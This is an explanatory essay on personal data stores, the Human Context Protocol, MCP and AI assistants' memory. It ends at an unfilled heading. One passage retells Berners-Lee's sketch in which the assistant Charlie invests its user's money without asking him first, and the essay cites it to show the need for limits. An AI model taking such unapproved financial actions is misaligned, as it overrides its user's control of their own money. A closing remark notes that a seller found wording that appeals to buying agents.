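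Refusing to answer can reveal information too. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated long series of conversations between users and AI assistants. Simulated users without health insurance declined to discuss insurance more often than insured users, and a refusal made the model more likely to guess that a user was uninsured. A store could avoid this by refusing such questions for everyone, including people with nothing to hide.

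### Asking again and again

Small answers can also reveal the data when combined. Suppose the traveller's store never discloses the budget and only says whether a room at a given price is affordable. The booking service assumes that the limit is a whole number of euros from 100 to 199, which gives 100 possibilities. It asks about a room at 150 euros and gets a yes, which leaves 50. It asks about 175 and gets a no, which leaves 25. Questions about 162, 156, 153 and 151 all get a no, which reduces the possibilities to 12, 6, 3 and finally 1. Together, six yes-or-no answers, each harmless on its own, reveal that the limit is exactly 150 euros.

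One defence is to add random noise to the answers, but this works badly if the noise is new each time, because the errors partly cancel out when the service averages several answers. Suppose the store reports the budget with random errors with a standard deviation of 20 euros. The standard deviation of the average is 20 divided by the square root of the number of reports, so it falls to 10 euros after 4 reports and 5 euros after 16.

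*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect with medical measurements. With fresh noise each time, an attacker's average error in reconstructing the true values fell from 21.8% after one query to 6.2% after 16. Differential privacy, the standard mathematical guarantee for noisy answers, limits how much more likely any answer can be under one true value than under another. The error falls because this limit loosens with each independent report. If a single report is at most twice as likely for a budget of 150 as for one of 160, then 16 independent reports together can be up to 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as likely, which is enough to tell the two budgets apart with near certainty.

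Their solution, RootGuard, adds noise to each private value once, saves the result and uses it for every later answer. If the noisy budget is 163 euros, the store bases every answer about the budget on that figure, whichever service asks. The six questions about room prices would then lead the booking service towards 163, and asking again would reveal nothing new. The same goes for values calculated from others, such as a body mass index, which RootGuard works out from the noisy height and weight. The drawback is that the error is lasting. The booking service may offer the traveller a room at 160 euros, and if the traveller turns it down because of the cost, the service learns something about the real budget that the noise was hiding.

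A store can also limit how many questions a service asks or look for suspicious patterns. De Montjoye and colleagues give the example of a service that starts asking for a location every minute when it used to ask a few times a day. Such patterns are harder to catch if several companies share their answers, because each might ask only once or twice.

Some series of observations reveal little. *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads* (2026) examines whether an advertiser can infer private attributes from who responds to repeated targeted campaigns. As campaigns accumulated, the advertiser's accuracy, measured by AUC (where 0.5 is chance), rose from 0.532 to 0.636 in the main setting. The advertiser was seldom confident about any one person. Responses to ads are infrequent and noisy, whereas a data store normally gives a true answer every time.

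### What the service sees for itself

None of these designs covers what the booking service observes on its own site and adds to its platform profile. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that retailers can track signals such as mouse movements and the goods people leave in an online basket, and use them to tailor prices. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) presents a method that builds a written description of a shopper from clicks, scrolling and searches on Amazon.

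Software that browses for the traveller still leaves this trail, because the site can record the software's clicks. The trail may lack some human detail, such as hesitation over a photograph. Bookings also leave a trail, and after several of them the service can roughly estimate the traveller's budget without querying the store.

### If the service's goal stays the same

Limiting disclosure protects the traveller best against uses of data that have nothing to do with the booking. A service that never received the trip history can't sell it, lose it in a security breach or pass it to an insurer. The Puda results suggest that this protection need not reduce quality much, at least for holiday ideas. But the planner in that study had nothing to sell. A booking service could supply a module that picks the three suitable hotels with the highest commissions, even while the traveller's data stays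 private.

The amount of data is also a poor guide to how much a service can do with it. The 150-euro limit is a single number, but it is the one a service needs to steer the traveller towards more expensive rooms. Years of trip history might be less useful for that purpose. Similarly, the insurance score discloses very little about the household except what affects the premium. A store that releases as little as possible can still release what hurts its owner most, so the traveller has to consider what the service will use each answer for.

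The traveller can avoid most of these questions by using an agent that takes the full list of forty hotels and compares them itself. But the booking service would have to agree to send the list, and the agent would have to be able to judge forty hotels.

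## How do AI assistants change the design?

A language model can compare forty hotels in seconds from a plain description of the traveller. In Solid, two booking services interpret a budget the same way only if both support the same vocabulary, whereas any current assistant can read "at most 150 euros a night, and no carpets because of my asthma". A traveller who changes assistants can therefore keep the same description.

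Personalisation has always combined information about a person with a program that can interpret it, according to *The Future of Personal AI* (2026). The report came out of a workshop that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI held in March with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and AWS, Amazon's cloud business. For three decades each kind of data had its own program, and only the company that collected the data could make much sense of it. A general-purpose model can now interpret calendars, emails, purchase records and medical notes, sometimes less precisely than a specialised program but with much less setup. The scarce part is now the information about the person, and chatbots are collecting a lot of it because people tell them things they would never type into a search box.

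Assistants that work across several services also need one shared set of facts. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) lists OpenClaw, Hermes and Gemini Spark among the agents that already read email, run errands and shop. Without shared facts, an agent that books a hotel, orders medicine and moves a meeting has to collect the same information in three places. *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, describes how frustrated people get when a system forgets their preferences or asks for the same information again.

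The company behind the assistant can solve that problem by holding the assistant's memory. Alternatively, the user can hold a context layer, a model that several assistants and services can query under permissions the user sets.

### Does combining the data help?

*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that only users can bring together all the information about themselves. Amazon has a record of someone's laptop purchase and Google has a record of their searches, but neither company knows whether the laptop was a gift. In a test of this idea, fifteen people downloaded their own records from Amazon, Google and Twitter/X and gave them to agents built on Claude, Anthropic's language model.

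In one task, Claude used a year of a person's records to predict what they would buy on Amazon in the next three months. It ranked their real purchases among 40 other products. With Amazon records alone, at least one real purchase ranked in the top five in 86.6% of 351 trials. Adding Google searches and YouTube histories raised this to 90.0%.

In the other task, Claude suggested YouTube videos and participants said whether they would want to watch each one, without knowing which records it was based on. They wanted to watch 53.3% of the suggestions based on YouTube records alone and 61.6% of those based on all the records. Most of the improvement came from suggestions meant to go beyond their usual viewing, where the share rose from 45.3% to 58.3%.

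These results show that one company's records contain useful information about what a person will want from another. The study compared Claude with less data to Claude with more, so it doesn't show that a person with an assistant can outperform Amazon's own system, which also learns from millions of other customers. Wang and colleagues accept this, and expect the best results from combining the two. The improvement on purchases was also small, and was measured among only fifteen people.

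### The Human Context Protocol

Assistants that share one set of a person's preferences need a common way to read and change them. *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Human Context Protocol (HCP) for this purpose. Language models increasingly act for people and can work from preferences that people express in their own words. Shah and colleagues conclude that preferences should form a separate layer that the user governs and any AI system can query within limits. An earlier version of the paper, *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, sets out three design principles: storing preferences in natural language, sharing only what each use requires, and combining strong authentication with the ability to revoke access.

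The protocol puts a server between assistants such as ChatGPT and memory managers, the programs that store and retrieve what an assistant should remember. A memory manager can be as simple as a saved conversation or as complex as a database that searches by meaning. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is building a reference version with the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports. In the lab's design, the server has three functions: schema definition, preference search and preference update.

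For the traveller's hotel, the assistant might first use schema definition to find out what kinds of preference the store holds and in what form, such as hotel budgets in euros per night. It would then search the store for anything relevant to three nights in Lisbon and receive the budget and the need for a smoke-free room. If the traveller said they had slept badly above a bar, the assistant would use the update function to add a preference for quiet streets.

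Searching and updating resemble *ask* and *tell* in Personis, the framework from Kay's group in Sydney. Personis served applications that programmers had written to use it, whereas a language model can work out from the schema how to use an unfamiliar store. The server doesn't depend on the internals of the assistant or the memory manager, so the traveller could replace either and keep the other.

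*Position*, the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, considers counterarguments about adoption and market incentives. Adoption is difficult because a protocol is of little use until assistants support it, and their makers have little reason to support it until people ask for it. Incentives may be the harder problem. Shah and colleagues list easier switching between services as a benefit of HCP, but a company that already holds millions of users' memories would see that as a loss. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) argue that AI companies have every reason to hoard this information and no compelling reason to share it. If they are right, support is more likely to come from new companies, which have no stored memories to protect, or from companies that the law requires to provide it.

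### Alice changes mathematics platforms

HCP covers the exchange between an assistant and a store. The Stanford workshop report also describes what should support that exchange. Its main example is Alice, a student who has spent several months learning mathematics on a platform called Math Kingdom and wants to move to another, Fantasy Academy, without starting again.

The design has five parts. A memory store holds the entries, an authorisation service checks permissions, and a context router picks what to disclose. An audit log records every access and change, and a tool interface lets outside programs add, search, update and delete entries. Information passes through these parts in three stages, which the report calls observation, digestion and serving.

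While Alice is still at Math Kingdom, the platform begins collecting observations about her, for example that she often gets word problems wrong. With her permission, it submits them to the store through the tool interface. The store keeps each one as a candidate entry, with a note of its source, so that she can inspect and correct it.

During digestion, software turns candidates into lasting entries by merging duplicates, linking related entries, summarising them and resolving contradictions. If Alice's score for word problems has gone up since the autumn, the new score must replace the old one. Each finished entry is readable text with a date, a source, a category and a level of confidence. According to the report, this stage must keep what Alice has said about herself separate from what a program has inferred, so that a bad month doesn't become a permanent trait in her record.

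Serving begins when Alice logs in to Fantasy Academy and gives it access to "math-related mastery signals and learning preferences". When the platform requests her data, the authorisation service checks that the platform's token is valid and covers this category. The router then selects only the entries the task needs. For a first lesson on functions, it might send her score of 0.60 for domain and range and the note that graphs help her. The log records who received what and when. Fantasy Academy fits the information into its own curriculum and sends new results back to her store as she learns.

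This improves on a Solid pod because the router can release one entry without the rest of the document, and the system must keep a log. But Alice's permission is a phrase in ordinary language, so somebody has to decide what it covers. The sample profile gives one line of provenance for everything, so the origins in this table are guesses.

| Entry in Alice's profile | Probable origin | Does her permission cover it? |
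|---|---|---|
| Linear equations 0.92, factoring 0.78, word problems 0.48 | Math Kingdom's estimate | Yes |
| Confuses inverse with reciprocal | Math Kingdom's estimate | Probably |
| Wants worked examples first | Alice or Math Kingdom | Yes |
| Placement exam in 8 weeks | Alice | Unclear |
| 25–30 minutes on weekdays, 60 at weekends | Alice | Unclear |
| Large text and high contrast | Alice | Unclear |

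Fantasy Academy would teach Alice better with all six entries. But the last, her preference for large text, could also reveal that she has poor eyesight, and it is hard to say whether it is a learning preference or health information. If a language model does the routing, its choices may vary from day to day. Its mistakes do less damage if the authorisation service first removes every category Alice hasn't approved, because the model then chooses only among entries she was willing to share.

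Alice may not be the one who decides, either, because schools often choose learning software and consent on their pupils' behalf. The workshop left open how families could have more say.

The example also conflicts with one of the report's principles. Serving is supposed to provide only the context for a defined task and period "rather than bulk export of a profile", yet Fantasy Academy imports Alice's profile within minutes and keeps using it. The report says that trust in the system must not depend on "voluntary downstream compliance", but after the import it does depend on that, as it did with pods.

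Because both platforms write to the store, they can also influence what others later read there. A company that sells lessons could record lower scores than Alice deserves. The source label would show which company wrote the scores, but not whether they are correct. In the report's other example, a boy's vaccination record is marked "confirmed" even though it was last updated in February 2026 and lists a flu vaccination from October 2026.

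Finally, the two platforms have to define a score of 0.55 the same way. Natural language helps with preferences such as "graphs help", but a number needs a shared definition. The workshop participants wanted open standards before anything else, and companies are still proposing competing ones. Sygil PBC's *Sygil Protocol* (2026), an Internet-Draft from July, offers its own schema and query grammar for personal data. In October, Sierra, Meta, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart announced a Personal Agent Protocol. But Dina's *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (2026) reports that Stripe and Shopify already take part in a rival protocol that Visa runs.

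### The Model Context Protocol

Many assistants already have a standard way to connect to an outside data store. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic developed and anyone may use, defines how an AI application (the client) requests data or actions from another program (the server). Ten assistants and twenty services would need up to 200 separate connections without a common protocol, but each of the thirty has to support MCP only once. Moure and colleagues counted well over 5,000 MCP servers in August 2025, and by then OpenAI and Google had announced their support.

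MCP standardises how an assistant connects to a memory store, but not what the store should offer. Moure and colleagues found that memory servers already existed but had no agreed standard for their tools, data fields, permissions or forms of consent. HCP could fill part of that gap. Moure and colleagues describe several possible arrangements. The user might choose one central memory server that every assistant reads and updates, or each assistant might act as a server for the others. Sensitive memories could stay on the user's own device while the rest are shared.

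Authorisation is optional in MCP. A server that uses it over the web follows OAuth 2.1, a version of the technology behind the screens where people approve an app's access to their account. The server can then limit what each client may do, but these limits cover less than they seem to.

Suppose the traveller's assistant is connected to two MCP servers, one for the traveller's memory and one for the booking service. The memory server checks that the assistant may read health entries, and releases the note about asthma. The assistant then writes its own request to the booking service, which the memory server does not control. With a Solid pod, the booking service had to request the health record itself, and the pod could refuse. Here, the assistant already has the record and decides what to pass on. A setting such as "never tell booking services about my health" works only if the assistant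 follows it, or if a separate program checks the assistant's outgoing messages.

Services also decide what they offer through MCP. The booking service could run a server that returns its ten most profitable hotels instead of all forty and still follow the protocol. Moure and colleagues point out that Reddit, Twitter and Meta have begun charging for outside access to their data or closed it off, and that platforms rarely share the behavioural profiles they use for personalisation. A new service can therefore get a person's posts and files but not the inferences a large company has drawn from them.

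### Goals and limits as well as facts

A list of facts can include a traveller's budget without specifying how much the assistant is allowed to spend. Liu and colleagues propose a user-controlled intent layer meant to hold both. They distinguish it from an LLM profile, their term for the memory an assistant builds from a user's statements and past conversations. The user can read and correct this profile, but it mainly describes who they are, while an intent layer also includes how the assistant should act for them at the moment.

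For the Lisbon trip, the layer could record that the traveller is speaking at a conference and wants quiet until Thursday. It might add that they would accept a longer walk, but not a steep one, for a cheaper room. It could also let the assistant reserve a room with free cancellation but require it to ask before paying for anything.

No single format suits all of this. Liu and colleagues note that natural language is expressive but hard for software to process reliably. Embeddings work well for searching, but a user can't read or dispute them. Simple tags such as "quiet" are readable but can't record exceptions or end dates. They suggest combining the formats by keeping the user's own words, attaching structured fields for scope, time, source and permissions, and using embeddings for retrieval.

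The fields matter most for limits, because the traveller loses money if an assistant misreads the rule about payment, but only some sleep if it misreads "quiet". A rule that exists only as text in a language model's input may also get lost in a long conversation. It is safer to store the rule in a form that ordinary code can check before a payment goes through. The Stanford workshop report also recommends combining models with fixed rules and policy filters.

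Liu and colleagues leave open how to handle conflicts between stated wishes and behaviour, which come up in small decisions. After one booking at 180 euros, the assistant could follow the traveller's 150-euro instruction, their latest choice, their earlier commitments or its own idea of what is good for them, and these would sometimes lead to different hotels. A readable layer is also more dangerous if stolen than a platform profile, because anyone can understand a page explaining what a person is worried about this month, while a thief can do little with a long list of numbers.

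### Charlie, from sketch to product

In *Charlie works for Bob*, Berners-Lee (2017) imagined an AI assistant that knows its user's personal data. Bob is tired of AIs that work for other people, so he gets Charlie, who works "legally, ethically and algorithmically" for him. Because Bob trusts Charlie, he gives it his financial, health and social data. Charlie does a better job with that data, so Bob trusts it more.

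The sketch also shows why an assistant needs limits. Charlie, the assistant, asks Bob before ordering food for his vegan relatives, but it has already invested a little of Bob's money in a start-up without telling him first. It did this mainly to give him something in common with his mother-in-law.

Inrupt is now turning Charlie into a product. Bruce (2025), in *Why Agentic Wallets™?*, recalls that the company's founders expected to wait about twenty years for it, but powerful AI arrived early. Inrupt's *Charlie Makes an Appearance* (2026) describes Charlie as a layer between a person and any language model. The person's data is stored in a vault built on Solid. When the person asks a question, Charlie selects the relevant data and removes anything that identifies them. It then alters the remaining details so they are close enough to the truth for a useful answer but too vague to give the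 model an exact picture. In an interview in New Vision's *Tim Berners-Lee calls for AI to preserve 'original values' of web* (2026), Berners-Lee says Charlie will "tweak" personal information before it reaches tools such as ChatGPT or Claude.

In the 2017 sketch, Charlie was the AI, and it worked well because it had all of Bob's data. The product instead relies on another company's AI for much of the reasoning and tries to limit how much that AI learns about the user. Bob may still trust Charlie with everything, but the model that answers his questions gets incomplete and slightly false information about him.

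Inrupt offers no measurements of how well this works, which probably depends on the question. Changing the traveller's budget from 150 euros to 145 would do little harm, but changing the dose in a question about medicine could do a lot. A substitute vague enough to hide asthma may also no longer lead to a room without carpets. The alterations also need to stay the same from one question to the next, as they do in RootGuard.

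Inrupt calls the vault user-controlled and says that Inrupt can't see the data, but it also says the vault stays under the control of "a trusted entity", such as a bank, a government or a telecommunications company. It plans to offer Charlie through banks, telecoms companies and retailers, and warns them that AI platforms will otherwise come between them and their customers. The traveller might therefore get Charlie from a company that has its own products to sell. Inrupt's *Meet Charlie* says the assistant will also recommend which AI to use for each task, and AI companies will have a commercial interest in that choice. Charlie was still in development in June 2026.

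In *Privacy for Agentic AI*, Schneier, who joined Inrupt in 2019, expects any useful assistant of this kind to need as much access and trust as people now give their email provider, social network or smartphone.

### When a remote model manages the memory

Charlie is meant to filter data before a remote model receives it. Stanford HAI reports that most deployed memory systems instead send the user's information to outside models to summarise it, filter it, organise searches and check the results.

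This undoes part of the separation. A model has to read about both the traveller's asthma and their weekend in Rome to decide that only the asthma matters for a hotel search. The booking service may receive only two facts, but the company that runs the model has received everything the model read. Digestion can expose even more, because it starts with raw conversations before any software has removed the irrelevant or embarrassing parts. Even a store on the traveller's own laptop can send most of its contents elsewhere over a month.

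The user's controls may not reach the model provider. Alice can see Fantasy Academy in her list of permissions and remove it, but the provider might not be on the list, because it receives her data as part of the memory manager's normal operation. Unless the audit log also covers calls to the provider, it will list the platforms that read her scores but not the provider, which read nearly everything. She can delete an entry from her store, but the provider's copy lasts as long as its terms and the law allow.

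Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to their own proposal. Each platform now has a fragment of a person's life, and someone who gives all the fragments to one AI provider could end up worse off. They reply that the dependence on remote models is temporary, because models that needed a data centre a year ago now run on consumer devices. They add that secure hardware can protect the larger jobs, that data-protection law also applies to AI companies, and that users can change providers.

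Their experiment shows how appealing remote models are. The participants kept their raw files on their own computers, and software disguised sensitive details before Claude processed the records. But Claude runs on remote servers, so a version of each person's searches and purchases still left their computer. Local models are improving, as Wang and colleagues say, but so are remote ones, and people who want the best answers may always be tempted to send their data to a remote model.

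The case for local models is stronger if they only manage the memory. Picking the five entries that matter for a hotel search is easier than planning the whole holiday, and a small model may do it well enough. Stanford HAI recommends training small models for such tasks and letting them handle sensitive material on the user's device, using a larger remote model only when the user explicitly agrees. The traveller's laptop would read the full history and send the remote model only a request for quiet rooms without carpets for under 150 euros. The laptop also has to decide what counts as sensitive, because a remote model can't do that without reading the material first.

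## Who has used these systems, and why so few?

Companies have offered to hold people's data for them since the late 1990s. The first ones called themselves infomediaries and planned to act as intermediaries between customers and marketers. AllAdvantage tracked its members online and paid them for the data, while Lumeria's members supplied the data themselves. *A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures* (Narayanan, Barocas and colleagues, 2012) reports that all the commercial attempts of that period had failed within about five years. New start-ups then tried again, and a 2010 white paper from one of them, Mydex, repeated much of what Lumeria had written a decade earlier.

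Personal, founded in Washington in 2009, raised $30 million. Its Data Vault, which opened as a test version in November 2011, encrypted sensitive data so that the company couldn't read it. According to news reports, co-founder Shane Green predicted that the average American would soon make over $1,000 a year by giving marketers limited access to their data, but the company never backed up that figure. A CNET reviewer objected that people had to trust a new company with sensitive data and then spend time entering enough of it to be useful. Personal added a tool that filled in online forms, and in 2016 it turned to software for managing data at work. In August 2017 it merged with digi.me, a European company with the same business model, and the workplace software became a separate business. This history doesn't show how many people kept using the vault.

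### The BBC's pods

The BBC began working with Solid in 2019. According to Inrupt's *The BBC shows its audience the future of personal data access*, a 2021 prototype called My PDS brought people's Netflix and Spotify histories into a pod and used them to recommend programmes. Research Live's *A private life* (2023) reports that in a survey of 1,500 people aged 16 to 55, 68% of those under 35 were open to using a personal data store. It also reports that people who tried the prototype liked its health and finance sections best. The media section, which the BBC most needed to succeed, was less popular, so the team looked for a better use and came up with watch parties.

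BBC Together + Data Pod opened to the public in October 2022. *BBC social TV personal data project* (Mann, 2022) describes it as a "large scale trial". Friends could watch programmes together online, and the app saved a record of what each person watched, and with whom, in that person's pod. Viewers could edit the record, delete it or share it with the BBC, which could no longer fetch it if they withdrew permission. The opening screen had three buttons, one of which was labelled "I don't understand Data Pods".

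The app counted how many people used it and how many shared their data, but neither Inrupt nor Research Live gives the figures. Eleni Sharp, head of product at the BBC's research department, considered the project a success so far, with many repeat visitors. They may have come back for the watch parties rather than the pods.

### Flanders

Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, made the largest promise. Inrupt's *Flemish government* announced that all 6.5 million citizens would be able to activate a pod. In November 2024, a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *Belgian Region Trials Web Founder's Data Privacy System* described a rollout to 7 million. Both figures are roughly the region's population, so they count the people who could have a pod.

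The documented uses are much narrower. Athumi, a public company the region set up to handle sensitive data, opened its pod platform in May 2023. At first, job applicants could use it to send a certified copy of their diploma to the recruitment agency Randstad. Hasselt University's *The role of SOLID technology in healthcare* (2025) adds student certificates, a survey of patients after a hospital stay and a survey of people with a rare blood disease. Bloomberg may have meant the hospital survey when it reported that five hospitals had begun storing information about patient visits in pods.

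Athumi's published figures cover all its work, including its platforms for property sales and underground cables. Its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024), lists 5,332 connected organisations and 913,000 transactions. The cable service alone handled 283,229 requests in 2023. *Sovereign Data Spaces* (2026), by Athumi's chief executive and chief technology officer, De Vidts and Van Den Brande, gives totals of 13,396 organisations and more than 23 million transactions. Neither document gives the number of people with a pod.

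Conventional apps have done well in the same region. Digitaal Vlaanderen's *Jaarrapport 2025* reports over one million downloads of the region's app for citizens. UZ Leuven's *1.5 million Belgians use the same digital care app* (2025) describes a patient portal that 40 hospitals share. Many Belgians evidently want to see their records on a phone, but that doesn't mean they want to hold the records themselves. Nearly half of the Flemish respondents in a survey reported by The Brussels Times expected to use a data vault in the near future, but they may not all do so.

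### Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network for short public posts, separates jobs that one company handles at most social networks. Each user has an identifier that doesn't depend on any host. A personal data server stores the user's posts, likes and follows. Relays collect new material from all the servers, and apps use it to decide what to show. The software engineer Dan Abramov compares these apps to old blog readers, which all drew on the same blogs. On Mastodon, an older network, the app and the hosting are bundled together.

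A Bluesky user can therefore keep their identity when they move to another server, whereas a Solid user may lose theirs if their WebID is on the old provider's domain. Fortune reported in February 2024 that Bluesky was about to let people host their own data. The network grew from 25.9 million to 41.2 million accounts in 2025, but that total includes accounts on the company's own servers as well as accounts hosted elsewhere, according to Feedbagel's *Bluesky publishes first transparency report*. Probably very few are hosted elsewhere, because new users get space on a company server unless they arrange something else. The number of servers wouldn't show how many accounts are hosted elsewhere, because Bluesky runs many servers itself. Belshaw's *Are we decentralised yet?* treats all the company's servers as one when measuring concentration.

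The separation makes it easier for users to leave an app, but it does little for their privacy. The posts are public, so any app can read them, and an app can still keep its own record of what each user looks at.

### The 2012 critique

Bluesky fits some advice that Narayanan and colleagues gave in 2012. They called a decentralised copy of Facebook a "futile endeavor" but thought short public posts were a realistic goal, because plain text needs few shared formats and public posts need few access rules. They also advised developers to offer something besides privacy, because people rarely choose a product for its privacy. Bluesky offers custom feeds, and by early 2024 it had about 25,000 of them, including some about cats.

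Their paper tries to explain why most other projects failed, and some of the reasons are technical. Spam detection, search and recommendations based on similar people are hard without everyone's data in one place, and a system spread over many machines is less reliable and often slower. An AI assistant removes part of this difficulty, because it can search one traveller's records and suggest hotels without a central database. But it can't warn the traveller that three other guests with asthma complained about a hotel last week unless someone collects the complaints. *Improving Data Minimization through Decentralized Data Architectures* (2023) proposes letting a central service run privacy-protected queries across many personal stores, and argues that this could help a kind of product whose adoption "until now has been lackluster".

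Narayanan and colleagues also note that open standards don't guarantee that systems work together. In 2012 developers had several standards to choose from for identity alone, and they still had to agree on details as small as the formatting of a status update. Facebook, meanwhile, could add a feature within days. AI assistants have weakened this objection more than any other because preferences no longer need a shared vocabulary, but identity, permissions and payments still need exact agreement.

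The economic arguments have held up better. A large company spreads the cost of hosting, security and advertising over millions of users, and an assistant adds the cost of running a model. Athumi had sales of about €289,000 in 2023 and lost €4.3 million, a loss that a government can afford for longer than most start-ups can. Most online services began as centrally controlled businesses, and Narayanan and colleagues suggest that they may have stayed that way by historical accident, even if a decentralised market would have worked equally well. The market for assistants is younger, but its largest companies already hold the memories their assistants have saved about users.

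An intermediary's market can also unravel. An infomediary needs both customers and businesses to deal through it, but either side may gain by dealing directly. Suppose a hotel chain offers 10% off to guests who bypass their agent and share their travel history. Big spenders, whom the hotel most wants, accept first. The hotel then assumes that anyone still using an agent is a bargain hunter and makes them worse offers, so more guests leave their agents. AI agents save people more effort than infomediaries did, which gives them a reason to stay, but the discount is just as tempting. Narayanan and colleagues say they don't know why intermediaries survive in other markets, such as recruitment, but not in this one.

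The cognitive arguments concern what the owner of a data store has to do and understand. People had to install software and make many more decisions about their data. They could create security holes by configuring the software badly, and most had no way to check whether its cryptography worked as promised. Assistants, which many people already have, help a good deal because they can suggest permissions or write the access rules that pod owners struggle with. But people who can't judge whether a rule is safe can't check the rules an assistant writes for them.

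Finally, Narayanan and colleagues question whether control is the right goal. They imagine someone who wants complete control over their data. That person couldn't use a rented server, because the company that owns it would obey a court order to hand the data over. They would need a machine at home, audited open-source software, hardware they could trust, and the time and skill to manage backups and security. Even then, anyone who received the data could pass it on. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that privacy is better understood as information flowing according to the norms of the context it came from. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss their case with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. AI assistants have made the home machine easier to set up, but recipients can still pass the data on.

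### One person, several pods

Solid allows a person to keep everything in one pod, but organisations have tended to supply pods for their own purposes. The BBC's opening screen described its pod as "Provided by the BBC". De Vidts and Van Den Brande distinguish pods that the government controls from pods that the media sector controls. A traveller in Flanders could end up with one pod for diplomas, another for television and a third from a bank. In *Data Portability Revisited* (2025), Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues call Inrupt's whole approach "enterprise-centric" because it mainly helps data move between organisations. One of them co-founded Prifina, a company with a competing approach.

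This would bring back some of the scatter that pods were meant to end. Fenwick and colleagues calculate that *n* services need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections if every service exchanges data directly with every other, which is 21 for seven services and 3,160 for the 80 they suggest a typical consumer might use. A single pod would reduce the 3,160 to 80, and three pods would need at most 240, so three pods would still avoid most of the connections. But the traveller would have three lists of permissions to check, and three providers who could change their terms.

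Separate pods limit the damage from a breach, since a thief who gets into the television pod can't reach the diplomas. An assistant could read all three pods and present them as one, but it would then have access to everything. An essay on personal context from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes this difficulty: "I want one unified view; no agent should have one."

### Why a service might refuse

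A booking service that accepts the traveller's own model has to give up control of data it holds. Vandercruysse, D'Hauwers and Bourgeus (2023), in *Citizen-Centric Personal Data Storage in The Public Sector*, call this a collective action problem, because the first organisations to join lose that control and may get little in return, although everyone could benefit if enough of them joined.

Suppose ten travel companies each hold a tenth of all travellers' records. The first to open its records, with its customers' permission, gives nine competitors access to its tenth and receives nothing. If all ten open their records, each gains access to the other nine-tenths. A company that starts with 60% of the records has less reason to join, even if all the others do, because it gains access to 40% while its competitors gain access to the 60% that gave it an advantage. Fenwick and colleagues likewise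 find that large technology companies have little economic incentive to make their systems work with those of other companies.

Even public bodies with no competitors were hard to interest in pods. Vandercruysse and colleagues approached 135 Belgian public organisations about them, and just under 10% agreed to an interview. Those that declined mostly said that their computer systems were immature or that they made little use of personal data.

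A service may also doubt that an outside model is accurate. The traveller can claim a budget of 150 euros while being willing to pay 200, but a platform profile built from past bookings is harder to fake. Randstad can trust a diploma because the government certifies it, and it needs the diploma because it has no copy of its own. Pods may spread first where a service needs a document that someone else can vouch for. A booking service that has years of the traveller's purchases needs such a document much less.

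A service can also have a reason to accept an outside store. Sharp told DataEthics that holding people's data to shape services "carries a regulatory risk", which the BBC's design was meant to reduce. A public broadcaster can accept that argument more easily than a company that makes its money from profiles.

### Moving an assistant's memory

People who switch assistants can already take some information with them, but in September 2026 the Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* described progress as "inconsistent and very incomplete". The initiative, which works with companies on tools for moving data, divides an agent into a model and a harness. The harness is everything around the model, including its memory, files, tools and limits on what it may do. Most of what makes an assistant personal is in the harness, and people can move only parts of it.

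| What the assistant uses | Can the user move it? | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Past conversations | Usually, as a download; Google has guidance for importing such data into Gemini | Which old remarks still apply |
| Saved memory | Claude can export and import it | Details that the assistant never saved |
| Files, connected tools and permissions | No settled method | Work in progress, and rules such as "ask before paying" |
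| The company's own inferences | Generally not | Patterns the old assistant had learned |

Fenwick and colleagues complain that companies answer requests for data with JSON files, which are useful mainly to programmers. This matters less now that assistants can easily read JSON, but they may still misinterpret it. If the traveller's conversations mention a budget of 100 euros in 2024 and 150 in 2026, the new assistant has to work out that the second replaced the first. It may also be unable to tell whether "dislikes large hotels" was the traveller's own statement or the old assistant's guess. The O'Reilly essay recommends labelling each entry with who wrote it, and its author hasn't yet seen a product that does this for entries written by agents.

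Memory moved this way is only a copy. If the old company keeps its version, the two will differ as soon as the user tells the new assistant something new. Someone who uses three assistants would have to repeat the transfer whenever anything changed. The Data Transfer Initiative adds that companies now sell the model and harness as one product, which makes personal data harder to extract but gives regulators a single company to hold responsible.

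### Have assistants created the missing demand?

According to the O'Reilly essay, Solid and vendor relationship management never had mainstream demand, but AI agents are now creating it. An assistant needs to know a lot about someone to be useful, so ordinary people now have a reason to want a personal data store, even if they never call it that. There are some early signs of this in the note-taking apps Bear and Craft, which use MCP to connect to assistants and now let users choose which notes an assistant may read.

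Still, people can want an assistant that remembers things without wanting to hold the memory themselves. Someone who uses only one assistant gets most of the benefit from its built-in memory, with no store to set up. The Data Transfer Initiative mentions that a post about portable memory on OpenAI's developer forum attracted little interest, though one post is weak evidence. Demand for a separate store should be strongest among people who, like the essay's author, use several assistants and are tired of repeating themselves. The best evidence of demand would be a count of people who connect two or more assistants to the same store and keep them connected, rather than another survey of intentions.

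The author's attempts suggest who might meet the demand. A folder of text files on a laptop worked for a year, but it was hard to reach from a phone, and the author's family, who use agents every day, would never have managed it. A private web server made the files easy to reach from a phone but left the author running a service with "exactly one customer", including its security and backups. The third version uses Apple's iCloud, because the author reasons that most people already have a digital home with Apple, Google or Microsoft. The author accepts that this invites lock-in and wants the whole store to be exportable as plain text at any time. An export would let a user leave Apple, but until then the company holding the store would also offer its own assistant.

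## Do services treat people better when an agent stands between them?

Most of the evidence about independent agents comes from simulations, because so few people use one. An agent could help its user by choosing better from what services already offer, or by leading services to improve their offers because poor ones stop selling. The experiments mainly test whether agents choose better. Their services usually follow fixed rules, and in the one experiment where a seller adapts to the agent, the seller finds wording that appeals to the agent.

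### Reordering a service's list

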